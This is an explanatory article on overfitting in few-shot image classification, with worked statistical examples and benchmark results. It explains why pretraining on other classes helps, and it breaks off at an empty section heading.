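# Overfitting in few-shot learning, and how pretraining on other classes reduces it

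## What is few-shot learning, and what counts as overfitting in it?

Few-shot learning is machine learning from only a few labeled examples, usually no more than ten or twenty per class. Ordinary image classifiers need far more, often hundreds or thousands of labeled photographs per class, and collecting that many is expensive and sometimes impossible. The survey *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao et al., 2020) gives the example of drug discovery, where new molecules have few real biological records because of toxicity, weak activity and poor solubility.

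The main obstacle to few-shot learning is overfitting. A model fitted to a handful of examples usually gets those examples right and new ones wrong. The most common remedy is to train the model first on a lot of data from other classes, so that it has less to learn from the few examples.

A program that must tell five bird species apart after seeing one labeled photograph of each is doing a 5-way 1-shot task. "5-way" means there are five classes, and "1-shot" means there is one labeled example per class. With five photographs of each species, the task is 5-way 5-shot, and the program has 25 photographs to learn from. In general, an N-way K-shot task has N classes with K labeled examples each, or N × K examples in all. In a zero-shot task, the program has no labeled examples and must rely on other information, such as the written names of the species.

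The labeled photographs the program learns from are called the support set. Researchers then test it on other photographs of the same five species, called the query set, and count how many it names correctly. Random guessing is right one time in N on average, so a score of 20% on a 5-way task is no better than chance.

### Base classes and pretraining

Few-shot methods usually use a second, much larger dataset, whose classes are called the base classes. In the bird example, these might be a hundred other species with dozens of photographs each. The five species in the task are the novel classes. In the standard setting, which Tang, He and Qin (2025) follow in *Connecting Giants*, no class is both base and novel.

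Pretraining is the stage in which a neural network learns from this larger dataset, before the few-shot task. The network has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called its features. One of the backbones Tang and colleagues use, the 12-layer ResNet-12, produces 640 features per image. The head is a small classifier that takes the features as input. A linear head holds one list of weights per class. It multiplies the features by a class's weights and adds up the products to get that class's score. A further step converts the scores into probabilities.

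In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, Chen et al. (2019) describe a simple way to reuse such a network. They first train the backbone and head together on the base classes. Then they discard the head, which can only classify images into base classes, and freeze the backbone so that its weights no longer change. Finally, they train a new linear head on the support set, a step known as linear probing. For five species and 640 features, the new head has 3,200 weights, which is a small fraction of the whole network but still a lot to determine from five photographs.

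One alternative is training from scratch, which fits a whole network, starting from random weights, to the support set alone. Early few-shot work did this, according to *Few-shot Molecular Property Prediction* (2025). A prototype classifier averages the features of each species' support photographs and assigns a new photograph to the species with the nearest average. Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the pretrained network on the support set. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small subset of the network's weights or a few added pieces, such as LoRA (small matrices added to the existing weights), adapters (small extra layers) or prompts (extra trainable inputs).

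### Expected risk, empirical risk and overfitting

Training requires a measure of how wrong the model is on each example, called the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

What matters to a user of the bird program is its average loss over all the photographs of the five species that it might ever meet. This average is the expected risk. Write *h* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label, ℓ for the loss and *p* for the distribution from which inputs and labels come. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the expected risk is

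$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\,\ell(h(x), y)\,]$$

Nobody can compute this number, because *p* is unknown. Training therefore minimizes a substitute, the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the *I* labeled examples in hand:

$$R_I(h) = \frac{\ell(h(x_1), y_1) + \ell(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(h(x_I), y_I)}{I}$$

In the 5-way 1-shot task, *I* is 5. With many thousands of examples, the empirical risk is normally a good guide to the expected risk, so a model that minimizes one comes close to minimizing the other. With five examples, the two can be far apart. Wang and colleagues call this the core issue of few-shot learning. The model that does best on the support set can't be relied on to do well on new examples, and the resulting error adds to the error that even the best available model would make.

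A model overfits when it has a low loss on the support set and a high loss on new data. For example, suppose the program gives the right species a probability of 0.99 for each of its five support photographs, so its empirical risk is about 0.01. On new photographs it is just as confident but right only 40% of the time, and in the other 60% of cases it gives the right species a probability of 0.01. Each of those mistakes has a loss of about 4.6, so the expected risk is about 2.8. A program that ignored the photograph and gave every species a probability of 0.2 would have a risk of only 1.6, even though the overfitted program is right twice as often as guessing would be. Loss and accuracy can therefore rank models differently, and most few-shot papers report accuracy.

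### Why accuracy on the support set is uninformative

In few-shot learning, checking how well the program does on the photographs it learned from is nearly useless for detecting overfitting, because almost every method scores at or near 100% on them.

In the prototype classifier, for example, when there is one photograph per species, each average is that photograph's own features. Every support photograph therefore lies at distance zero from its own prototype, and the classifier labels it correctly however poor the backbone is. Linear heads have a similar problem. Five feature lists of 640 numbers each are almost always linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so a linear head can fit any labels, including wrong ones. Swapping the names of two species in the support set would leave the support accuracy at 100%.

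*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) includes a baseline with no training, which compares the raw pixels of a query image with those of each support image and picks the closest match. It gets every support image right, since each image matches itself best. But on 5-way 1-shot tasks built from ordinary photographs, it got only 23.0% of the query images right, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Five examples per class raised this only to 26.6%.

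A perfect score on the training examples does not prove that a model is bad. *Training neural audio classifiers with few data* (2018) reports experiments that trained prototypical networks, which learn features suited to a prototype classifier, on a few sound recordings. The networks reached 100% accuracy on these recordings, but their accuracy on test recordings did not fall afterwards.

So a large gap between support and query accuracy is normal in few-shot learning, even for good methods. It is more useful to compare the query accuracy of different methods on the same kind of task. If pretraining reduces overfitting, accuracy on new photographs rises while accuracy on the support set stays at or near 100%.

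### How researchers produce a score

The score on a single few-shot task depends heavily on luck. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, fine-tuned DINOv2-small, a pretrained image model, on 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. Accuracy on one task could be below 50% or above 80%, depending on which images were in the support set. In a task that involves identifying species, one unusual photograph, taken from behind or in poor light, can greatly reduce accuracy on the whole task.

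For this reason researchers average over many artificial tasks, called episodes. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) set out the usual procedure in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*. The evaluator takes a large labeled dataset of novel classes and picks N of them at random. For each class the evaluator then draws K support images and a fixed number of query images, typically 15. The model learns from the support images and classifies the query images, and the fraction it gets right is the accuracy for that episode. The evaluator repeats this *T* times, always starting from the same pretrained network, and reports the mean accuracy with a 95% confidence interval:

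$$\bar{A} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of accuracy across episodes. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected risk is the error rate. This mean accuracy then estimates one minus that risk, averaged over many possible tasks and support sets.

A common choice for *T* is 600, and papers from late 2026, such as *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*, still use it. Chen and colleagues also used 600 episodes and reported 42.11% ± 0.71 for their frozen-backbone method on one set of 5-way 1-shot tasks. By the formula, that margin implies a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so individual episodes often scored in the low thirties or low fifties, even though the mean looks precise to within a point.

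That precision is more limited than it appears, because the episodes reuse the same images. One of the datasets that Lafargue and colleagues examined, a collection of textures, has 840 test images. Six hundred 5-way episodes with 5 support and 15 query images per class use 60,000 images, so each image appears about 70 times. With one pretrained model and one type of classifier, the usual interval was ±0.52 points. Using each image only once widened it to ±4.50. The usual interval accounts for the randomness of drawing episodes from a fixed set of images, but not for which images the dataset happens to contain, so a method that wins by a point might not win on new images of the same kind.

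### From one-shot learning to the benchmarks

*Toward Green and Human-Like Artificial Intelligence* (Tsoumplekas, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of using earlier learning to speed up later learning back to at least the 1980s. In computer vision, the idea developed in the 2000s as one-shot learning. *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (Li, Fergus and Perona, 2006) started from the hypothesis that a system that has learned a few categories "the hard way" should be able to learn further ones more efficiently. They built statistical models of faces, airplanes and spotted cats, and used them to derive a prior, a probability distribution over plausible settings of the model. They then updated this prior with the few available images of a new category.

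Li and colleagues tested the method on 101 categories. With one to five training images, it correctly judged whether a picture contained the object about 70 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling all 101 categories apart was much harder. With three training images per category, the method was right 10.4% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. They also tried estimating a single best set of parameters from the same prior, which did worse. They argued that, with few examples, a single estimate is "likely to overfit the data points", whereas their method averages over many plausible parameter settings.

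Neural networks later came to dominate the field, and Vinyals and colleagues (2016) gave it much of its present form. They tested every method on N-way K-shot tasks and trained their network on episodes too. They also built miniImageNet, a benchmark of 100 classes from ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled photographs. Each class has 600 color images of 84 × 84 pixels, so the dataset is small enough to fit in memory. Vinyals and colleagues trained on 80 classes and tested on the remaining 20. Most later work uses the split that Ravi and Larochelle introduced in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning* (2017), which has 64 base classes, 16 validation classes for choosing settings such as training length, and 20 novel classes.

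The other common benchmark is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, or about 59 per species. Wah, Branson and colleagues introduced it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* as a test of classifying birds and locating their body parts, not for few-shot learning. Chen and colleagues split the species at random into 100 base, 50 validation and 50 novel classes. A 5-way episode from the novel species is the bird task described above. CUB's classes are all birds, so they vary less than miniImageNet's, and telling them apart can depend on small details of plumage or beak.

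The linear probe of Chen and colleagues (2019), with a small four-layer backbone, scored 42.11% on miniImageNet with one example per class and 62.53% with five. On CUB it scored 47.12% and 64.16%. By 2025 Tang and colleagues had reached 81.30% and 89.96% on miniImageNet, and *Phase-Aware Spatial-Frequency Fusion for Few-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) reports 83.80% and 94.05% on CUB. Better ways of learning from a few photographs account for only part of that rise. Backbones have grown, and some methods use outside knowledge. Tang and colleagues, for example, use a language model to write descriptions of the classes and CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, to process them. The large public collections used for pretraining may also include the "novel" classes, and Caltech, which distributes CUB, warns that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet.

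## Why does fitting a handful of examples fail?

A learner's error on new data has two parts. Approximation error comes from the limited set of rules the learner can choose from, and estimation error comes from having too few examples to find the best rule in that set.

Let *H* be the set of rules that the learner can choose from, for example every possible linear head on a given backbone. Let *ĥ* be the best rule of any kind, *h\** the best rule in *H*, and *h_I* the rule in *H* with the lowest empirical risk on the *I* support examples. The total error is the average amount by which the risk of *h_I* exceeds that of *ĥ*, and Wang and colleagues split it into two parts that add up to it:

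$$\text{approximation error} = R(h^*) - R(\hat{h}), \qquad \text{estimation error} = \mathbb{E}[R(h_I)] - R(h^*)$$

where the expectation averages over the support sets that the learner might draw. The approximation error depends only on *H*, so more examples do nothing for it. The estimation error generally shrinks as examples accumulate. In few-shot learning it is large, which is why Wang and colleagues trace the core problem to an "unreliable empirical risk minimizer", their name for *h_I*.

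An obvious remedy is to make *H* smaller, since a learner with fewer rules to choose from needs fewer examples to choose well. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (Bendou, Gripon and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with image features from a pretrained network. It describes each class by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution around the class average, and compares two versions. The simple version uses one spread for all directions and all classes, while the detailed version estimates a separate shape for each class. With fewer than about 14 examples per class, the simple version came closer to the distribution measured on all the available images, but with more examples the detailed version did.

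However, a small *H* may contain no good rule. Wang and colleagues point out that real problems are usually too complicated for very simple models, so *H* has to be restricted in a way that keeps a good rule, and the few examples can't show which restriction does that. The information must come from elsewhere, as extra training data, a restriction on *H*, or a better way of searching *H*, such as a good starting point. Pretraining can restrict *H* if the backbone stays frozen, or provide a starting point if the backbone is fine-tuned.

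### Too many rules fit the same examples

In the 1960s the electrical engineer Thomas Cover worked out exactly how many labelings of a set of examples a linear rule can fit.

Take *n* photographs with *d* features each, and give every photograph one of two labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to do this. Write *C(n, d)* for the number of labelings that a linear rule can reproduce, where a linear rule is a flat boundary through the origin with one label on each side. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one photograph at a time. Some labelings of the old photographs allow a boundary that passes exactly through the new one. Tilting that boundary slightly puts the new photograph on either side, so each of these labelings produces two. Every other labeling produces only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so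 there are *C(n, d − 1)* labelings of the kind that doubles. This gives

$$C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1), \qquad C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

The only assumption about the photographs is that no set of *d* or fewer of them is linearly dependent. With four photographs and two features, a linear rule can reproduce 8 of the 16 possible labelings. When *n* is no larger than *d*, the sum includes every term and *C(n, d)* equals 2ⁿ, so a linear rule can reproduce every labeling.

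A 2-way 5-shot task has ten photographs. With 640 features, a linear rule can fit all 1,024 ways of labeling them, only one of which is correct. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) gives the natural capacity of a linear rule as two examples per weight, the point at which it can fit exactly half of all labelings. For 640 features, that is 1,280 photographs.

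Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new one. He called a new point ambiguous if two linear rules both fit every training example but disagree about the point. By the same tilting argument, a point is ambiguous whenever the boundary of some rule that fits the examples passes through it. For a random labeling that a linear rule can fit, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is *C(n, d − 1)* divided by *C(n, d)*. This equals 1 when there are fewer examples than features, so with ten photographs and 640 features, every new photograph is ambiguous. When *d* is large, the probability stays close to 1 until there are about twice as many examples as features, and then falls as 1/(*n*/*d* − 1). Reducing it to one in ten takes about eleven examples per feature, or 7,040 photographs.

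This picture is pessimistic because Cover labeled the points at random. He noted that he was ignoring how real categories tend to bunch together and how training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the two groups. Real data also have fewer effective dimensions than features. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended Cover's count to such data and showed that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any sizable part of the data spans. If the photographs varied along only 20 directions of the 640, the capacity would be 40 instead of 1,280, and about 220 photographs would be enough instead of 7,040, though ten would still be too few.

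### Accidental features can decide

When many rules fit the support set equally well, the labels don't determine which one the model learns, and it can easily learn one based on a feature with no real connection to the class. If the only kingfisher in the support set is over water and the only jay is on a branch, the presence of water separates the two images as well as beak shape does.

With only a few examples, features unrelated to the classes can separate them perfectly by chance. Suppose the backbone computes 640 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with species, each present in a random half of all photographs. In a 2-way task with *K* photographs per species, each feature has probability 2 × (1/2)²ᴷ of separating the two species perfectly. With one photograph per species, that probability is one half, so about 320 of the 640 features do so. With five per species, the expected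 number falls to about 1.25, and with ten, the chance that even one does so is roughly 1 in 800. Extra examples rule out single accidental features quickly, although a linear rule can still combine several imperfect ones into a perfect fit.

The same thing can happen with much more data if the whole dataset contains the accidental pattern. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an experiment on photographs of dogs and cats in which the animals' color correlated with the label. A ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, relied on color when it started from random weights, but relied more on whether the animal was a dog or a cat when it was pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so this experiment can't show that training on *other* classes has the same effect.

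### Noisy averages: an example worked in full

A prototype classifier has much less of this freedom because it only averages the support features of each class instead of searching through the rules that fit. It still fails when there are many features and few examples, and we can calculate exactly how badly in a simple model.

Suppose the features of species A are centered at a point μ and those of species B at −μ, where μ has length 2, so the centers are 4 apart. Each of the *d* features has independent random noise with variance 1. Only the direction of μ helps to tell the species apart, and all variation at right angles to it is noise.

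A classifier built from the exact positions of the two centers would put its boundary halfway between them and misclassify a photograph only when the noise along μ exceeded 2 in the direction of the other center. Bendou and colleagues give the general error as 1 − Φ(*r*/(2σ)), where *r* is the distance between the centers, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. Here the error is 1 − Φ(2), or 2.3%, so no classifier can exceed 97.7% accuracy.

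With *K* examples per class, the classifier has to use averages, which are noisy. Each prototype equals the true center plus noise of variance 1/*K* in every feature. What matters for the decision is half the difference between the prototypes and the midpoint between them:

- half the difference is μ + *a*
- the midpoint is *b*

Here *a* and *b* are independent noise, each with variance 1/(2*K*) per feature. Now take a new photograph of species A, with features μ + *z*, where *z* is its own noise. The classifier gets it right when the score

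$$S = (\mu + a)\cdot(\mu + z - b)$$

is positive. Write *c* for *z* − *b*, which has variance 1 + 1/(2*K*) per feature, and multiply out:

$$S = |\mu|^2 + a\cdot\mu + (\mu + a)\cdot c$$

The term |μ|² is 4, and it is the average value of *S*, since the other terms average to zero. The variance of *a*·μ is 4/(2*K*). The variance of (μ + *a*)·*c* is the variance of each feature of *c* times the average squared length of μ + *a*, which is 4 + *d*/(2*K*), because each of the *d* features adds its own share of noise. These two terms are uncorrelated, so the variances add:

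$$V = \frac{4}{2K} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{2K}\right)\left(4 + \frac{d}{2K}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

By symmetry, the accuracy on species B is the same. The formula treats *S* as normally distributed, which is accurate to within about a percentage point for the cases below.

| Features (*d*) | 1 example per class | 5 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
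| 10 | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 | 67% | 84% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 65% | 91% |

With 1,000 features and one example per class, *V* is 2 + 1.5 × 504 = 758, and 4/√758 is 0.145, which gives an accuracy of 56%. About 750 of the 758 comes from *d*/(2*K*), the noise that the useless features add to the prototypes. With 10 features, *V* is only 15.5. Removing 990 useless features therefore improves accuracy as much as increasing the number of examples per class from one to about 44.

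In this comparison, the 10 remaining features contain all of μ. If they kept only part of it, so that the centers were 2 apart instead of 4, the accuracy ceiling would drop to 84%. This drop is approximation error in the sense above. With one example per class, the reduced features would still do better than all 1,000, with an accuracy of about 63% compared with 56%. With 100 examples per class, they would do worse, with 83% compared with 91%.

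A small support set doesn't reveal the problem. Bendou and colleagues show that noise inflates the measured distance between prototypes, adding 2*d*σ²/*K* to its square on average. With 1,000 features, a noise variance of 1 and one example per class, two classes whose real centers are 4 apart have an average squared distance of about 2,016 instead of 16. Their prototypes look about 45 apart, so two species that the classifier can barely tell apart seem well separated.

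### Why benign overfitting seldom helps

Large neural networks appear to contradict this, because they often have far more weights than training examples and fit the training data perfectly, noise included, yet make few mistakes on new data. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) studies this "benign overfitting" in linear classifiers. Researchers have also observed double descent, in which a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which it can only just fit the training set, and then falls again. If error can fall again in this way, a huge network fitted to five photographs might also do well.

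Double descent is a comparison between models of different sizes trained on the same data. It can explain why a very large network beats a medium-sized one, but the very large network's test error may still be high. Benign overfitting is a stronger property. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) defines it as fitting the training data perfectly while the test error approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve. In the Gaussian example, the test error would have to approach 2.3%.

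Most of the theory concerns the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This classifier matters because gradient descent, the usual training method, moves toward it when a linear boundary can separate the data. With one example per class, the maximum-margin boundary is the plane halfway between the two examples. The prototype classifier has the same boundary, so the 56% above applies to both.

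The conditions for benign overfitting explain the poor result. For data in *k* clusters, *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) requires the number of features *d* to be large compared with *n*², where *n* is the number of examples, and *n*|μ|⁴ to be much larger than *k*²*d*, where |μ| is the length of the shortest cluster mean. The Gaussian example leads to a similar requirement. When *d* is large, 4/√*V* is roughly |μ|²√(*n*/*d*), with *n* = 2*K*, which is large only if *n*|μ|⁴ is much larger than *d*. With one example per class, *n*|μ|⁴ is 2 × 16 = 32, compared with 1,000 features. Even with 100 examples per class, it is only 3,200.

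A strong enough signal can make up for having few examples. *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (2021) finds that, for fixed *n*, |μ| must grow faster than the fourth root of the number of features. In the example with 1,000 features and one shot, reaching 95% accuracy would take a |μ| of about 6.9 instead of 2. The two species would then be almost 14 noise units apart and practically never overlap.

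According to *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023), a maximum-margin classifier comes close to the best possible error only if there are many features for each example. The error is small if the variance of the features falls off slowly across directions and the classes differ little in the low-variance directions. Raw photographs fit these conditions poorly, since much of their variation comes from lighting, position and background. Benign overfitting, in which a linear head fits the support set perfectly and still does well on the query set, is more plausible after pretraining, if the backbone produces features in which the classes are far apart compared with the noise.

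### Training from scratch, and what regularization recovers

Experiments on networks with no pretraining agree with the theory, though most use more than a few shots. The survey *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) gives the usual range as tens or hundreds of images per class. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a network on 40 cats and 40 trucks from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs. Even with data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, the network classified all 80 training images correctly but only 80.6% of the validation images, where guessing would get 50%. Augmentation and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, each added only a few percentage points. A setting for weight decay, a penalty on large weights, came from an earlier exercise with a smaller network and did not transfer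 to this network.

Accuracy is much lower with ten images per class and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, trained several networks from scratch on such subsets. Without augmentation, ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with about 273,000 weights, classified 23.3% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A plain four-layer network with 27,000 weights reached 27.1%. A wider version of the plain network, with 398,000 weights, reached 30.1%, so fewer weights do not always mean less overfitting, and a network's structure matters too. These figures are somewhat high because Brigato and Iocchi used the best test accuracy each run reached.

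How much regularization improved accuracy depended on the data. On CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class, heavy dropout raised the wide plain network's accuracy from 30.1% to 31.9%, and adding augmentation raised it to 32.5%. On photographs of house numbers, with 40 images per digit, the same two steps raised it from 55.5% to 64.7% and then to 76.6%. Brigato and Iocchi chose the augmentation for house numbers to imitate changes in brightness and contrast, the main variation in the photographs that is irrelevant to identifying the digit. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, augmentation added about 3 percentage points with 10 images per class and about 20 with 320.

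More elaborate augmentation helps more. *HydraMix* (Reinders, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2025) trains a generator on the small dataset itself to combine parts of several images of the same class into new images. The paper compares this method on ciFAIR-10, a variant of CIFAR-10, with ordinary training and with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The table gives test accuracy by number of training images per class.

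| Method | 5 images | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.37% | 38.09% | 58.84% | 70.34% |
| MixUp | 33.41% | 43.03% | 66.16% | 74.23% |
| HydraMix | 39.05% | 48.84% | 68.95% | 76.24% |
| HydraMix and AutoAugment | 43.80% | 52.66% | 71.75% | 77.96% |

On this dataset, HydraMix helped about as much as doubling the number of labeled images. With 5 images per class it slightly beat ordinary training with 10, and with 50 it came close to ordinary training with 100. Adding AutoAugment, a ready-made set of image alterations, improved the results further. But Reinders and colleagues warn that AutoAugment's designers tuned it on the whole dataset, so it uses information a real few-shot learner would not have. Simpler tricks did not help at the smallest sizes. For example, blanking out random patches of the images gave about 29% accuracy with 5 images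 per class, no better than ordinary training.

With 5 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ordinary training reached 3.09% accuracy, MixUp 4.40% and HydraMix 9.48%. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the networks had learned something. HydraMix more than doubled MixUp's accuracy but was still wrong on about nine images out of ten.

Augmentation works in much the same way as removing dimensions in the Gaussian example. For instance, training on mirror images teaches the network to ignore the direction an animal faces. By contrast, shrinking all the weights of a linear rule by the same factor makes its predictions less confident, which can lower the loss, but doesn't change any of its decisions.

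In a few cases, augmentation nearly makes up for the lack of pretraining. *Rethinking Pretraining for Specialized Design Data* (2026) reports experiments on JONES-19, a collection of ornamental designs whose smallest class has 12 images. With one crop from each image, ImageNet pretraining improved class-averaged accuracy by about 18 to 22 points. With several crops from each image, the advantage for a ResNet-18 shrank to about 3 points. Cropping may be unusually effective here because ornaments often repeat the same motif, so a small crop may still show what the class looks like, whereas a crop of a bird photograph may contain only leaves.

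Wang and colleagues argue that hand-written augmentation rules can't fully solve few-shot learning, because nobody can list every change that keeps the label correct, and rules that suit one dataset may not suit another. For example, Brigato and Iocchi flipped CIFAR-10 images left to right but not images of house numbers, since a mirrored digit may no longer be the same digit.

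## What does training on base classes change?

Training on base classes can teach a network to ignore far more kinds of variation than hand-written augmentation can, because the photographs contain the variation. In CUB, for example, the photographs of a single base species differ in pose, light, distance and background. To give them all the same label, the network has to find features that change little with these conditions. If those features also change little across photographs of a new species, one photograph shows roughly where the others will lie in feature space.

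### The two stages

The first stage is the pretraining described earlier. The second uses the same frozen backbone for every task and fits a new linear head or a set of prototypes to the support set. On miniImageNet, the first stage uses 38,400 images. With 640 features, its head has 40,960 weights, which the researcher then discards. In a 5-way task, only 3,200 numbers depend on the support set.

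*Rethinking Few-shot Image Classification* (2020) reports that this procedure, with a linear head, outperformed the best few-shot methods of the time, including complex ones that use episodic training. The first stage also worked without labels, using a self-supervised backbone trained on a task constructed from the images.

A good first stage helps mainly by placing photographs of one species close together and those of different species far apart, so most of the rules that fit the support set also get new photographs right. In the Gaussian example, this is like moving the two centers apart while the noise stays the same. Having fewer weights to fit explains little of the success, since the new head can still fit any labels for five photographs.

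Freezing the backbone can also increase the approximation error. If no base species differ mainly in leg color, the backbone may discard leg color, and then no head can distinguish two new species that differ only in leg color.

### A formula for the error

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, give a formula that predicts a prototype classifier's error from the positions of the images in feature space. They wanted to explain how a brain could learn a new concept from a few examples, and they tested the formula on image networks and recordings from monkeys.

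Take a 2-way task with classes *a* and *b*. The images of each class form a cloud in feature space, with centers *x_a* and *x_b*. Let *R_a*² be the average squared distance of class *a*'s images from their center, and *R_b*² the same for class *b*. The prototypes *p_a* and *p_b* are averages of *K* support images each. For a query image *q* from class *a*, the classifier is right when this score is positive:

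$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}|q - p_b|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}|q - p_a|^2$$

The average of |*q* − *p_b*|² is |*x_a* − *x_b*|² + *R_a*² + *R_b*²/*K*. The three terms come from the gap between the centers, the query's distance from its own center, and the error in the prototype. The average of |*q* − *p_a*|² is *R_a*² + *R_a*²/*K*, with no gap to add. Half the difference between the two is the average score. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the score, and keeping only the main terms of that standard deviation, gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

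$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/K}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a K} + \dfrac{o_b}{K} + o_a}}, \qquad \text{error}_a = 1 - \Phi(\mathrm{SNR}_a)$$

Sorscher and colleagues write the error as *H*(SNR), where *H*(*t*) is 1 − Φ(*t*). Four properties of the clouds determine it:

- The signal *s* is |*x_a* − *x_b*|² divided by *R_a*². When it equals 1, the centers are as far apart as a typical image is from its own center.
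- The bias, *R_b*²/*R_a*² − 1, is zero when both classes vary equally and negative when class *a* varies more.
- The dimension *D_a* is the effective number of directions in which class *a* varies. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's axes, it equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² divided by (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). Fifty equal variances give 50. If one of the fifty directions has half the total variance and the rest share the other half, the dimension falls to about 4.
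- The signal-noise overlaps *o_a* and *o_b* measure how much each class varies along the line that joins the two centers. When the classes vary equally, each overlap is the signal times the fraction of that class's variance that lies along this line.

Suppose the signal is 1, the classes vary equally, the dimension is 50, and 5% of each class's variance lies along the line between the centers, so both overlaps are 0.05. With one example per class, the quantity under the square root is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.12. The SNR is then 0.5/0.346 = 1.44, and the error is 7.5%. The table compares this case with a lower dimension and a weaker signal, still with 5% of the variance along the line.

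| Signal | Dimension | 1 example per class | 5 per class | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 18% | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 17% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

With one example, cutting the dimension to 5 hurts about as much as halving the signal. More examples fully make up for the low dimension but not for the weak signal.

A high dimension helps by making the distance between a query image and its class prototype less noisy. Both deviate from the class center, and if the two deviations happen to point the same way or opposite ways, the distance is much smaller or larger than average. When the same amount of variation covers many directions, two independent deviations are almost always nearly at right angles, so the distance stays close to its average. The term 1/(*D_a* *K*) measures this noise. Where it dominates, doubling the dimension reduces the error as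 much as doubling the number of examples.

Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning*, which considers adding a new class to an existing classifier. Their rule averages the new examples and accepts an input if it reaches far enough in the direction of that average. Suppose the inputs from the old classes fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, and the rule accepts anything that reaches at least halfway to the surface in that direction. The rule then wrongly accepts at most 12% of old inputs in 10 dimensions and at most about 0.04% in 50. The argument fails if the old inputs crowd into a small part of the ball, so a large number of features does not help by itself.

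### Why some error remains

In the formula, *K* divides every source of noise except *o_a*, the variation of the query's own class along the line between the centers. Even with unlimited examples, when the prototypes equal the true centers, the error in the first row of the table falls only to 1.3%.

The prototype classifier always places its boundary halfway between the prototypes and at right angles to the line that joins them. If a class's examples form a long cloud that slants relative to that line, one end of the cloud crosses the boundary. Tilting the boundary might separate the two classes perfectly, but the prototypes are averages and contain no information about the shape of the clouds, so adding examples does not tilt it.

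A maximum-margin classifier can tilt its boundary because it uses the individual examples. Sorscher and colleagues compared it with the prototype classifier on features from a pretrained network. The two performed about equally with up to roughly eight examples per class, so the prototype classifier loses little by ignoring the shape of the classes when there are very few examples. With more examples, the maximum-margin classifier did better. A nearest-neighbor rule, which gives a query the label of the closest support image, did worse than both at small and moderate numbers of examples.

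*A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, Kishida's course paper reviewing the theory, describes a crossover between a regime where noise in the prototypes limits accuracy and one where the overlap does. In the example with dimension 50, the noise that shrinks with *K* falls below the part that doesn't by the second example per class. With dimension 5, the two are equal at five examples per class.

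The same division appears in a later theory for a different kind of task. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, studied yes-or-no decisions about underlying properties of an input, such as whether a shape is large or small. In their formula, the effect of dimension fades as the number of training examples grows. Some error remains, however many examples there are, if the network represents different properties along overlapping directions or if noise lies along those directions.

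### Why more dimensions hurt in the Gaussian example

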